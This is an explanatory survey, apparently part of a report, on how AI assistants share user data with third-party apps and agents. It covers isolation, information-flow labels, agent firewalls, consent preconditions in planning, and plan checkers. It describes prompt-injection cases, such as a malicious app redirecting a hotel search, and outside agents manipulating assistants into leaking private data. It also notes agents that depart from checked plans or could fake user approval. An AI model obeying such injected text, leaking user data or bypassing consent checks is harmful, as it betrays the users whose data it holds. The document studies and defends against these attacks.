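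The results in CONVERSE fit this pattern only loosely. GPT-5 completed nearly all of its travel plans and leaked the most, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and leaked less. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tested newer models, gives stronger evidence against a fixed link between task success and leakage. Agents using Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 generally leaked less than agents using recent Gemini models, Kimi K3 or Grok 4.6, although all completed ordinary tasks at similarly high rates. An operator may therefore be able to reduce leaks by choosing a different model, without making its assistant less useful.

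The same study found that repeating a task exposed leaks that had not appeared the first time. A bank that tested its assistant once and found no leak would have only weak evidence that the next customer's data was safe.

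## Can data sharing be enforced without seeing inside the agents?

An assistant's provider can't inspect third-party agents, but it can enforce rules on what the assistant sends them. These rules are hard to apply because the shared context mixes the user's information with text from every app.

### One context for all the apps

Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT puts everything from the apps in a conversation into one undivided context with no record of which app wrote what, so text from one app can change how the model uses another. They tested this with two apps of their own, a malicious sightseeing app and a harmless hotel app. When the user asked the sightseeing app about Tokyo and then asked for hotels, the model had the hotel app search in Osaka instead. The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models they tried.

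A user who got the wrong hotels would probably blame the hotel app or the model. The same weakness might let one app obtain what the user had told another, but Wang and colleagues raise this only as a possibility. They never published their own apps, so the apps didn't have to pass OpenAI's review.

On phones, Android runs each app under its own identity and checks permissions before passing data from one app to another. Apple's iOS confines each app to a closed area called a sandbox and limits how apps can communicate. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's apps have neither a separate identity within the context nor a checkpoint between them.

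Copying the phone design would not fully solve the problem. A phone's operating system can check who sent a message, what type it is and whether the sender has permission without interpreting the content. A language model has to read a message to judge it, so the message can influence the judgement. Wang and colleagues therefore expect some risk to remain wherever an app returns free text, even if each app has its own context.

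The shared context also lets the user combine apps in one task. She can ask ChatGPT to compare a price from a hotel app with an offer from a rewards app, which the model can do because it has access to both. When Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI in March 2026, the company ruled that they fell outside its reward programme for security flaws, which treated such attacks as a matter of model behaviour.

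### Giving each app its own context

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that keeps apps apart but lets them cooperate. A central *hub* is the orchestrator. Each app runs in a separate process, called a *spoke*, with its own memory and copy of a language model. Spokes can communicate only through the hub, and ordinary software, not a language model, carries the messages.

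Suppose the user asks IsolateGPT to email a colleague a report from her cloud drive:

1. The hub's planner, a language model, chooses the email app and notes that it may need help from the cloud drive app. If several apps could do the job, the user picks one.
2. The hub looks up any stored facts that the email app needs, shows them to the user, and passes them on if she agrees.
3. The email app's model plans the task and finds that it needs a file. It has a list of functions that the platform supports, but doesn't know which other apps she has installed.
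4. The email spoke asks the hub for a function that can fetch the file. The hub returns the required format for the request and the reply, without naming the app that will handle it.
5. The spoke sends its request in that format. The hub asks the user for permission, and adds a warning if its original plan did not include this exchange.
6. The cloud drive app finds the file, and the hub passes it back after asking the user again.
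7. The email app asks her to confirm before it sends the message, because she can't undo this step.

Software rejects any message in the wrong format. This works well for dates and numbers, but a free-text message can have the right format and still contain a malicious instruction, so the user has to check it herself. To reduce interruptions, she can grant permission for one use, for a session or permanently. She can't grant permanent permission for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or buying something.

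Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT and a version without isolation, both using GPT-4, against 1,598 attacks meant to take control of an app or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission request. Every request carried a warning, and the attack could succeed only if the user ignored it.

The study did not test whether people would heed the warnings. It also did not report how many permission requests ordinary tasks produce, since software approved them all automatically in the speed tests.

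Isolation can also prevent accidental leaks. In one trial, a made-up user booked a doctor's appointment through a health app, mentioning his recent heart surgery, and then booked a flight through a travel app. The travel app's description called for unspecified personal information. The version without isolation sent the app his medical history. IsolateGPT asked for permission first, and the user refused. But his refusal covered all the data in the request, so the travel app didn't get his name or email address either and had to ask for more details.

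IsolateGPT performed as well as the version without isolation on the test tasks. Wu and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the queries took less than 30% longer with isolation, but 42 of the 103 queries used no apps. When apps had to cooperate, isolation raised the average time from 25 to 49 seconds. In a sample of the queries, it also made the model calls cost 1.85 times as much. The researchers started each spoke from scratch for every query, so a system that kept its spokes running would be faster.

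### Tracking each piece of data

The traveller who refused to share his surgery would have been better served by a separate decision about each fact. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, describe a system that works this way. GAAP, short for Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy, uses *information flow control*, a technique that attaches labels to data and follows them through a program. It keeps four kinds of record:

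- The *private data store* holds the user's information as names and values. The model sees names, such as "income", but not the values.
- The *permission database* stores the user's decisions. Each entry says whether one item of data may go to one outside party.
- *Annotations* describe each outside tool. They specify which parties a call reaches and which of its inputs might come back in the reply.
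- The *disclosure log* lists each item that GAAP has sent, with the recipient and the time.

Suppose the bank's customer asks GAAP to apply for a loan using her income. The model writes a short program that looks up her income and sends it to the lender. GAAP runs the program itself, so the model doesn't see the figure. The figure enters the program labeled "income", and anything the program calculates from it gets the same label. Before the program calls the lender's tool, GAAP checks whether she allows this lender to have her income. If she hasn't decided yet, GAAP pauses to ask her and can save her answer for next time.

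The next day, she asks GAAP to forward the lender's reply to her accountant. The disclosure log shows that the lender has her income, so the reply might contain it, and GAAP labels the reply "income" unless an annotation rules this out. It then checks whether the accountant is allowed to have her income too. Without the log, she would have to notice that forwarding the reply could reveal what she earns.

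A program can also reveal data without sending it. If it emails a broker only when the customer earns more than $50,000, the email reveals something about her income even if it doesn't mention it. GAAP therefore labels every step that depends on a condition with the data used in that condition. If she refuses a disclosure, the program continues with an error message that carries the same labels, so the refusal doesn't reveal anything either.

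GAAP also treats the model's provider as an outside party. When the model needs to see a result before it can decide what to do next, GAAP asks the user for permission to show it any private data in that result. If the user agrees, every call in the model's next program carries the result's labels, because anything the model writes from then on could contain the data.

Stanley and colleagues guarantee confidentiality even against an attacker who can read everything the model receives, control everything it writes, and run some or all of the outside services. Such an attacker learns only the private data that the user has authorised for the parties they control. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A bank using such a system could promise that its assistant would not send a customer's income to any lender she had not approved.

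The promise would depend on several conditions:

- The customer has to keep private data out of her messages. GAAP treats them as public, so she would have to write "use my income" and not the figure. Many people would find this hard to remember, since telling an assistant the facts is the natural way to use one.
- The annotations have to be correct. If one wrongly states that a tool never returns the customer's income, GAAP will drop the label from the tool's replies. Stanley and colleagues propose a public library of annotations that anyone could check. When a tool has no annotation, GAAP assumes that it may return everything it has received.
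- The customer has to understand what she is approving. GAAP labels a file by its name, so it might ask whether to send "notes.txt" to a lender when she has forgotten that the file mentions her diagnosis.

GAAP also protects only confidentiality. A malicious instruction could still make the assistant do the wrong thing, as long as this didn't disclose anything without permission.

The researchers tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. GAAP blocked all of them. Against an unprotected agent, each attack succeeded on at least one task. Two other defences, which use a language model to judge actions or to write a policy for them, each failed against five of the seven.

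This protection made the agent somewhat less useful. GAAP failed two more of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent did. On two larger sets of tasks, it did about as well as the unprotected agent on one and 10% worse on the other, although the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure in those tasks. Some failures happened because the model wrote the instructions in GAAP's programs before it saw any results. In one task, the program had the model find the most recent email about resetting a password. The model picked a message from an unsafe address, and the rest of the program used that message without checking it.

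GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task over 100 tasks. Without saved permissions, it would have asked 3.8. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so saved answers probably helped more often than they would for someone with more varied requests. Running the two larger sets of tasks cost 2.9 times as much as with the unprotected agent, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. People might accept that delay for a loan application, but few would wait three minutes for a weather forecast.

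### Filtering what passes between agents

GAAP works best when outside services have fixed functions with known inputs. An outside agent that negotiates in ordinary language is harder to handle, because it can ask for anything and give a plausible reason. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters designed for this situation. One controls what the assistant reads from the outside agent, and the other controls what the assistant knows about the user.

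The incoming filter turns each message into a form with fixed fields, defined by a language *L* = (*K*, *V*, *T*). *K* is the set of permitted fields, such as "price per night". *V* gives the values or the type of value each field accepts, and *T* sets the rules for types such as numbers and dates. A language model fills in the form, then ordinary software deletes anything *L* doesn't allow. The software also replaces names that nobody could list in advance with codes such as "hotel_3", and restores the real names when the assistant replies.

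Suppose a travel agent asks for the user's prescriptions, saying it needs them to check medical compatibility. The form has no field for prescriptions, so the request never reaches the assistant. Claims of urgency and hidden instructions don't reach it either, because the form has no field for them.

The outgoing filter sits between the user's records and the assistant. It removes or blurs information before the assistant sees it, so the assistant can't reveal the original even if someone persuades it to try. For travel planning, its rules work roughly like this:

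| Information in the user's records | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Home address | A general area, such as "Paris area" |
| Exact age | A category, such as "adult" |
| Budget | A range |
| Dietary restrictions | The full information |
| Spending history, identity numbers, bank details | Nothing |

The rules depend on the task. For example, a travel assistant is allowed to learn about a user's allergy, but an assistant looking for a house is not. A language model applies the rules. Its only inputs are the rules and the user's data, so the outside agent can't send it messages to persuade it to make an exception.

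Claude Sonnet 4 derived the rules from simulated conversations involving two fictional users in each domain. It learned the fields of the incoming form from harmless conversations alone, because examples of attacks might have led it to add fields for information that no honest agent needs. For the outgoing rules, it also studied attacks, because it had to learn to distinguish sharing enough from sharing too much.

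Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters on CONVERSE, the benchmark of manipulative outside agents described earlier. Some of the team had helped create it. The table gives the results for travel planning with GPT-5. In the security attacks, the outside agent tried to make the assistant act against the user's wishes.

| Filters in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
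|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Outgoing only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Incoming only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The incoming filter reduced privacy attacks even more than the outgoing one did, probably because the assistant no longer saw the excuses that came with improper requests. The increase from 1.1% to 3.3% in the last column is within the margin of error.

With the filters on, privacy attacks across travel, property and insurance still succeeded 10.2% of the time with GPT-5 and 16.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. The filters generally didn't make the assistants less useful. In the travel tests, GPT-5 completed 95.6% of the plan with the filters and 96.6% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about four percentage points less with the filters, while two other models improved, perhaps because they had fewer distractions.

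The rules came partly from the benchmark's own attacks, which may have improved the results. But they also worked for fictional users whose conversations weren't used to write the rules. With GPT-5, travel attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time against these users, compared with 6.4% against the others.

Sharing less detailed information protected privacy much better than either sharing it in full or blocking it. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted an earlier defence that passes on each item in full if a model considers it relevant to the task and otherwise blocks it. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against that defence and 5.5% against the two filters. The filters had an advantage in this comparison because they were tested on the same users whose conversations had been used to create their rules.

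The incoming filter offers stronger protection than the outgoing one because software checks every incoming field, while only a language model applies the outgoing rules. Most of the remaining privacy failures happened because the rules let through too much detail. In one, the assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In others, a permitted field such as recent insurance claims contained free text with more detail than the task required.

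The incoming filter can't detect lies. An invented price passes if it is a valid number, and the assistant may have less reason to doubt it once the filter has removed the sales talk. The approach also suits tasks like booking a hotel, where designers can list most of the facts that matter, better than open-ended discussions, where this would be much harder.

### Reasoning about the recipient

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivacyFlow* that no fixed rule can cover every combination of person, fact and situation, so they have the model reason about each disclosure before it acts.

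PrivacyFlow first rates how sensitive the requested information is. It then plans the task and notes where each piece of information came from, why someone recorded it, who would receive it and what that recipient already knows. From this, it predicts what each recipient could infer from the new information. It then checks the plan against the norms of contextual integrity and decides whether to proceed, refuse or ask the user. It can also revise the plan, first by leaving details out, then by making them less precise or masking them.

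The prediction step addresses a kind of leak that labels may miss. In one example, a meeting agenda mentioned departures from a procedure and steps to correct them. It didn't mention an audit, but the manager under investigation could have inferred the audit from it. GAAP could ask the user whether to send the agenda to that manager, but she would have to spot the problem herself.

After approving a plan, PrivacyFlow passes it to a second model to carry out. No software forces this model to follow the plan, and the plan itself may be wrong. PrivacyFlow therefore makes a leak less likely but can't rule one out.

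Staab and colleagues tested PrivacyFlow on 986 series of everyday tasks involving email, calendars, notes and social media. Each series contained private facts and a hidden list of the people allowed to know them. PrivacyFlow raised the share of series without any leak by 22 to 55 percentage points across six models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share rose from 52.9% to 75.1%, so about a quarter still contained a leak. On three of the models, they also tried a simple instruction to protect privacy, which made little difference and sometimes increased leaks.

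PrivacyFlow's effect on usefulness varied widely between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average task completion score fell from 0.97 to 0.94, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, most of the new failures were on tasks where the agent leaked nothing with or without PrivacyFlow, so those failures brought no gain in privacy. PrivacyFlow also took 3.9 times as long with this model.

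The models also differed in how often they asked the user for permission. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 3.1% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 89.4%. Another language model played the user and approved most requests, so the study gives little idea of how real people would react to so many questions.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it checks | Who sets the rule | Requests to the user | Loss of usefulness |
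|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Data passing to an app or between apps | The user | Not reported for ordinary tasks | None in tests that approved every request |
| GAAP | Each labelled item and its recipient | The user | 1.5 per task | Up to 10% |
| Firewalls | The user's data before the assistant sees it, and messages from outside agents | A model, from sample conversations | None | From a loss of 4 points to a gain of 13, in travel planning |
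| PrivacyFlow | Planned disclosures and what recipients could infer | A model, case by case | On 3% to 89% of tasks in the examples above | 3 to 19 points |

These figures come from different tasks and models, so they can't rank the methods, but they suggest a trade-off between certainty and effort. IsolateGPT and GAAP are predictable because they use ordinary software to apply the user's decisions, but she has to make those decisions. The firewalls never interrupt her, but they apply someone else's idea of what she would want to share, which may differ from her own. For example, she might be happy to tell a travel agent her exact age, or unwilling to reveal even her general area.

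GAAP suits a loan application fairly well because the application needs a few well-defined items, the recipient is known, and a mistake could be serious enough to justify a question and some delay. The firewalls seem better suited to the earlier stage, when the assistant compares offers and each lender may ask for more than it needs. An assistant could combine the two by sharing only the customer's approximate income while it compares offers, then asking her permission before it sends the exact figure to one lender. The next section describes another option, which is to make permission part of the assistant's planning.

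All four methods control what leaves the assistant, but none controls what the recipient does with it. GAAP's labels don't follow the data past the lender, although the customer could at least learn from its log which lender to ask about her data. IsolateGPT restricts each app's network traffic to the app's own web domain but has no control over the developer's server at that domain.

The outgoing firewall reduces possible harm by giving the recipient less data to misuse. But Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that several vague facts, such as a region, a family structure and a rare allergy, may still identify someone when combined.

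## How can a planner make consent a condition of sharing data?

A planner can make the customer's permission a requirement of an action, just like the data the action needs. A loan request then requires her income, credit score and permission, and a plan that lacks any of them is invalid. Sreedharan and colleagues built this rule into the orchestrator of their bank assistant. The orchestrator applies it during planning, before any data reaches the lender.

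### How planning works

A planner works with a simple model of the world:

- A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Any fact outside the set counts as false.
- An *action* changes the state. Its *preconditions* are facts that must be true before it can run, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false.
- A *goal* is a set of facts that must be true at the end.
- A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which the goal is true.

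Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, gives a formal version that also handles numbers. Without the numbers, an action *a* can run in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that the state contains all its preconditions. The next state is

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) is the set of facts the action makes false and add(*a*) is the set it makes true.

Suppose the state contains only the fact that the assistant has the customer's email address. The precondition for looking up her bank record is this fact, and the effect is that the assistant also has her income. If the goal is to have her income, the plan is that single action. If the assistant doesn't have her email address, the plan needs an earlier step in which the assistant asks her for it.

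Most planners read such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes as the standard input format. One part of a PDDL problem defines the actions, and the other gives the starting state and the goal. The format is precise enough for a separate program to check a plan by applying each action in turn and testing its preconditions.

### Turning skills into actions

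In the bank assistant, each skill's developer writes a short specification of the skill's inputs, possible outputs and retry limit, along with a plain-language description. The orchestrator turns these specifications into PDDL actions and the user's message into a goal. For example, "I'd like a loan" becomes the goal of having a processed loan request.

The main fact in the model is known(*x*), which is true when the assistant has a value for *x*. The planner doesn't use the value itself, so it would produce the same plan for a customer who earns $30,000 and one who earns $300,000. This is good for privacy because the planner doesn't need to see the customer's figures. But it also means the model can't include rules that depend on a value, such as asking permission only for loans above a certain amount.

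A skill with several possible outcomes becomes several actions, one for each outcome. For example, a database lookup that may return either a full record or one with no credit score becomes two actions. The planner can choose whichever action leads to the goal, so its plans tend to be optimistic.

When a skill fails to provide a value, the orchestrator plans again. Once the failures pass the retry limit, it adds a fact called cannot_establish, which names the skill and the missing value. Every action that would get this value from this skill requires that fact to be absent, so later plans have to get the value some other way.

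### The bank loan, step by step

The loan skill's specification comes with a list of information that needs the customer's authorisation. Of the skill's five inputs, the list contains her account number, income and credit score, but not her ID or the loan amount.

Any skill that takes a listed item has the extra precondition that the customer has authorised it. The only action that can satisfy this precondition is asking her.

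The table shows one version of the problem. The loan skill's inputs and the types of skill available come from the paper. The other details, including the exact contents of the bank record and the separate step for uploading a scan, are illustrative.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Look up record by email | known(email) | known(account number), known(income), known(credit score) |
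| Look up record by account number | known(account number), authorised(database skill) | known(income), known(credit score) |
| Ask for a scan of her ID | None | known(ID scan) |
| Read the scan | known(ID scan) | known(valid ID) |
| Ask permission for a skill | None | authorised(that skill) |
| Ask for any other missing value | None | known(that value) |
| Submit the loan request | All five inputs known, authorised(loan skill) | known(loan processed) |

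Suppose the customer has signed in with her email address and asked for $10,000. The starting state contains known(email) and known(loan amount), and the goal is known(loan processed). A shortest plan has five steps:

1. Look up her record by email.
2. Ask her for a scan of her ID.
3. Read the scan.
4. Ask her permission to send her information to the loan skill.
5. Submit the loan request.

Every valid plan must include step 4, because the loan request can't run unless authorised(loan skill) is true. That fact is false at the start, and only the permission action makes it true. Enforcing the rule therefore doesn't depend on a language model remembering it, as it would with a privacy prompt.

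The precondition can also steer the assistant towards routes that use less sensitive data. In this example, to look up the record by account number, the assistant would need two extra steps, asking for the number and then for permission to give it to the database skill. Looking it up by email address is shorter because the address isn't on the list. Sreedharan and colleagues describe their orchestrator as looking for the shortest sequence, but they ran their planner, Cerberus, in its "agile" version, which aims to find a plan quickly and doesn't guarantee the shortest one.

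Suppose the lookup returns no credit score. The orchestrator plans again and may retry the lookup. If the failures pass the limit, it adds cannot_establish for the email lookup and the credit score. The next plan could ask the customer for her score. If she doesn't know it, the orchestrator removes that action from the model too. If no other route exists, the assistant should tell her that it can't complete the request.

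The paper doesn't describe what happens if she refuses permission. In this model, authorised(loan skill) would stay false, so the planner would have to find another lender or stop. The assistant should not ask again as it might retry after an ordinary failure, because repeated requests could pressure her into agreeing.

The precondition also lets the assistant ask for permission at any point before the loan request. If it asks at step 4, it can show her the exact figures it is about to send, while asking at the start lets her refuse before she uploads her ID. A designer who cares about the order could add another precondition, for example that the assistant must have permission for the loan skill before it asks for the scan.

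### Ask once per agent or once per item?

Sreedharan and colleagues considered two consent models. In the first, the assistant asks the user for consent once for each skill or agent, before first sharing private information with it. In the second, the assistant asks once for each item of data, when it fetches the item. They made the first model the default because it involves less back and forth with the user.

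In a third model, which is not in the paper, the planner asks the user about every combination of agent and item. The table compares the three models for *m* agents and *n* sensitive items.

| Consent model | Most prompts | One lender, three items | Four lenders, three items | What the assistant can share without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per agent | *m* | 1 | 4 | A new item with an approved agent |
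| Once per item | *n* | 3 | 3 | An approved item with a new agent |
| Once per pair | *mn* | 3 | 12 | An approved item with the same agent for a new purpose |

The default needs fewer questions for a single loan application, but asking once per item needs fewer when the assistant sends the same three items to four lenders. Which approach needs fewer questions depends on whether the assistant deals with more agents or more kinds of data.

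Each of the paper's models requires consent in some cases where the other does not. Suppose the customer approves the lender when it needs only her account number. If the lender later needs her credit score, a planner using the default model sends it without asking her again. A planner that asks once per item would ask her, because her credit score is a new item.

The credit card offer described earlier shows the opposite gap. If the assistant asks once per item, her approval to share her income for the loan also covers the card issuer, which she may never have considered. The default would ask her again, because the card issuer's skill is a new recipient. The default is probably better when the main worry is which companies get her data, and asking once per item is better when a few trusted companies could receive many kinds of data.

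Asking about every pair catches both cases, but not a change of purpose. A lender could receive her income for a loan in January and again for a marketing offer in June. A designer could add the purpose to the authorisation, but the user would then have to answer more questions. Permission could also expire. For example, submitting a loan request could make authorised(loan skill) false, so the next request would need a new approval. Expiry would also help if her income had changed, since the planner doesn't distinguish an old value from a new one.

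An assistant that replans can disclose data in ways the customer may not expect. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that shares a user's address with one provider while trying to book a restaurant. The attempt fails and the assistant tries elsewhere, but the first provider already has the address. A loan assistant could do the same with lenders. Under the default model, it would ask the customer again before contacting the second lender. If it only had to ask once per item, it could contact one lender after another without asking again.

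### How many questions will people read?

Extra prompts protect the customer only if she reads them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a permission system called Conleash with 16 people who used AI agents. Before the test, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample was small and recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, but these answers suggest that twelve prompts for a loan comparison could produce less real consent than four.

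Conleash prompts users less often by reusing their earlier decisions when a new request falls within the same limits. In the study, it allowed 41.9% of calls this way. All 16 participants said they would prefer to follow Conleash if it advised asking them and a language model disagreed. Several said that its decisions followed limits they had set themselves.

People do not approve everything, though. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that 95.1% of participants chose "always share" for at least one decision. But the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8% when the agent also requested data it didn't need. Some people evidently noticed the unnecessary requests and refused them.

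A planner can help because it works out several steps in advance. The assistant could collect all the disclosures in a plan and show them on one screen, with a row for each lender and a box for each item. With four lenders and three items, the customer would still make twelve decisions, but she would be interrupted only once. She could see that one lender needed more than the others. If the plan changed later, the assistant would need to ask only about the new disclosures. Sreedharan and colleagues did not test such a screen, and their paper reports no user study of either consent model.

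### Where the guarantee can fail

The precondition guarantees that no plan sends a listed item to a skill the customer has not authorised, as long as the model is accurate, but several things could make the model inaccurate.

Whether the planner asks for consent depends on which items are listed as sensitive. The list in the paper's example leaves out the valid ID, although an identity document may show a customer's full name, date of birth and photograph. The loan skill still needs her permission, because it takes three items that are on the list. But the skill that reads the scan takes none, so the assistant can send it her ID without asking. If an outside company ran that skill, the company would receive her ID without her consent, even though the planner had followed its rules.

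The list also doesn't cover information that a skill derives from other data. Suppose a skill takes the customer's income and returns an "affordability band" from A to E. The band reveals something about her income, but it has a different name, so the next skill can receive it without permission. A stricter version could extend the restriction to such results, as GAAP does with its labels. This would be safer but would produce more questions, some unnecessary.

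A language model could draft the list, but its mistakes would carry over into the plan. Staab and colleagues examined 200 steps on which PrivacyFlow, their system for reasoning about disclosures, had failed with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The first mistake came during the initial assessment of how sensitive the information was in 27% of them, and when the model planned the task and described the data involved in another 63%. In one case, a customs broker asked broadly for technical specifications, and the model treated the request as authorisation to send a secret formula.

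*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in systems that enforce formal rules. Whether information is "sensitive" depends on the context, which a formal rule can't easily express. Developers often have a language model translate their written policy into formal rules and don't validate the result, so the software may correctly enforce the wrong rule. For a bank, a person should at least check the list against every input the skills accept.

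A skill's declared inputs also have to be accurate. Sreedharan and colleagues call their skill specifications approximate, which is reasonable when a mistake only leads to a failed call and a new plan. A mistake about which data a skill reads is harder to notice. For example, a skill could declare only the loan amount and then read the customer's income from Verdi's shared memory. To prevent this, the orchestrator would have to give each skill access only to the inputs it declares.

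Another gap is that, in the paper's outline, the orchestrator normally sends the user's whole message to each agent in the plan. If a customer writes, "I earn $52,000 and need a loan," an agent that receives the message learns her income, even if income isn't one of its declared inputs. A safer orchestrator would extract the values first and pass on only those the agent needs.

The permission rule also depends on the shared vocabulary described earlier. If the list contains "income" but a lender's skill asks for "annual earnings", the orchestrator may not recognise that the skill needs permission. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an assistant without a shared vocabulary could match similar names as it runs. The assistant would need to ask the user whenever a match is uncertain, because a missed match would disclose the data without asking.

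Finally, the orchestrator must do only what the plan contains. The planner-based orchestrator avoids sending every request to every agent because it doesn't use previews, in which agents estimate whether they can help. But Sreedharan and colleagues suggest adding previews later to reduce failed plans. An outside agent could then receive the customer's request before she had approved anything, unless the permission rule also covered previews.

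### Plans that a language model writes

The bank assistant needs a specification for every skill and a way to turn each kind of request into a goal. A language model can handle a wider range of requests, but its plans are less reliable. Kang tested several openly available models on 2,296 small planning problems with actions much like those of the bank assistant, including one that asks the user for a missing value. The best model produced a valid plan for about 85% of the problems that had a solution.

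All the models had trouble recognising problems with no solution. This could be a serious weakness when sharing data requires consent, because a customer's refusal may leave no acceptable plan. A model that can't recognise this may propose a plan that ignores her refusal. Kang's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

Having a language model write the PDDL for an ordinary planner doesn't remove the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models on one benchmark mostly got the format right but described the correct planning problem only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. When the description is wrong, a planner would produce a valid plan for the wrong problem.

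In several recent systems, therefore, a language model writes the plan, and ordinary software checks it against fixed rules before it runs. GAAP, described earlier, also analyses a program before running it, but it checks permissions during the run.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for assistants that use third-party apps. A language model first writes a plan from the user's request alone, without seeing which apps she has installed. The plan uses imaginary apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. The system then matches each imaginary app to a real one and checks where the data would go.

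Every piece of data has a label, and every app has a clearance. In the paper's example, a plan loads the user's bank details and emails them. The bank details are labeled "financial", but the email app is cleared only for "personal" data, so the software rejects the plan. The system can then use another suitable app that has the right clearance, but it stops if there isn't one.

ACE blocked all 1,054 attacks in a standard test, but the attacks tried to make the assistant call an app that the user hadn't asked for, so the result is weak evidence of how well the data labels work. With the best pair of models, ACE chose and ran the right apps 75.2% of the time. Li and colleagues also warn that the user has to label every source of information, including her own requests, and that the system won't detect leaks of anything she fails to label. An incomplete list of sensitive items has the same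 weakness.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks data for both secrecy and trustworthiness. Secret data can go only to a destination cleared to receive it, and untrusted data can't control an action that requires trusted data. The model writes one complete plan per request, and the software either runs it exactly as written or rejects it. When a later request needs an earlier result, the model receives a description of the result without its contents, much as the bank's planner works with known(income) and not the figure. The stored result keeps its labels, so secret data is still treated as secret in later requests.

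With a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, these checks reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time without the checks, so the test could show little benefit from adding them. Most of the rejected plans used untrusted information in an action that required trusted information, such as a payment based on details from an email. Consent to share data concerns secrecy, so a system that checked only secrecy might reject fewer plans, but Girrens and Wang did not test secrecy checks separately.

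He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use rules about the order of actions, which makes their system the closest to the consent precondition. One rule for an online shop requires the assistant to authenticate the user before it changes anything. Another, for an airline, requires it to check that a passenger hasn't already flown before it cancels the booking. A consent rule could take the same form:

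∀*c*: Send. ∃*c*′: Ask. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.item = *c*.item ∧ *c*′.agent = *c*.agent ∧ *c*′.answer = yes

This means that every call *c* that sends an item to an agent must follow a call *c*′ that asked the customer about the same item and agent and received the answer yes. It is the "once per pair" model written as a rule that software can check.

If a plan breaks a rule, Soteria tells the model what went wrong and lets it revise the plan up to eight times. It then checks each action again as the plan runs. The second check is necessary because the language model that carries out the plan can depart from it, and because some plans never pass the first check in full. He and colleagues measured this on 50 airline tasks:

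| Parts of Soteria in use | Rule violations, GPT-5.4 mini | Rule violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 13 | 27 |
| Plan checked before it runs | 10 | 24 |
| Checked plan built from ready-made parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, plus a check before each action | 0 | 0 |

Checking the plan alone removed few violations. A bank that used a language model to carry out its plans would therefore need to check each disclosure as it happened, even if the plan included the right consent step. This is less of a risk for the original bank assistant because its orchestrator calls the planned skills directly.

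Soteria had no violations in any of its main tests, which covered 207 tasks and four models. But He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the software used to block them, so the result shows that the software enforced those rules, not that they were complete. The researchers had a language model draft the rules, then checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each set of tasks, but they still found missing and incorrect rules when they reviewed the results.

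Unlike SPA, Soteria generally completed more tasks within the rules than the alternatives. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52% for the same model without protection. The gain was less clear with GPT-5.4 mini. Over five runs with fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best alternative 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as GPT-5.4 mini without protection.

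The chance to revise a rejected plan may explain part of the difference from SPA, though the two studies used different tasks, models and rules. Girrens and Wang don't allow revisions, because a model could keep changing an unsafe plan until the software accepted it. That risk is greatest when the rules have gaps.

Programming languages offer another way to check plans. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes a program whose data types express the rules, so the standard check for type errors also rejects forbidden data flows.

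ACE and SPA stop when no plan satisfies their rules, whereas the bank's planner can ask the customer to permit the disclosure. An assistant could combine the two approaches by having the language model add a consent step to a rejected plan and resubmit it. The customer's answer would have to come directly from a button or form that the model can't operate. Otherwise, the model could mark a disclosure as approved without asking her, and the plan would still pass the check.

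## How can a planner explain what was done, how and why?

The bank's customer sees a couple of questions and then a loan decision, but not the steps in between. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore let her ask afterwards what the assistant did, how it obtained a piece of information, and why it needed that information.

They note that an expert user, such as a loan officer, could use the answers to improve how the assistant combines skills. They also cite European data protection law, because the skills fetch and use her information in the background. This raises the question of whether the answers also tell her where her information went.

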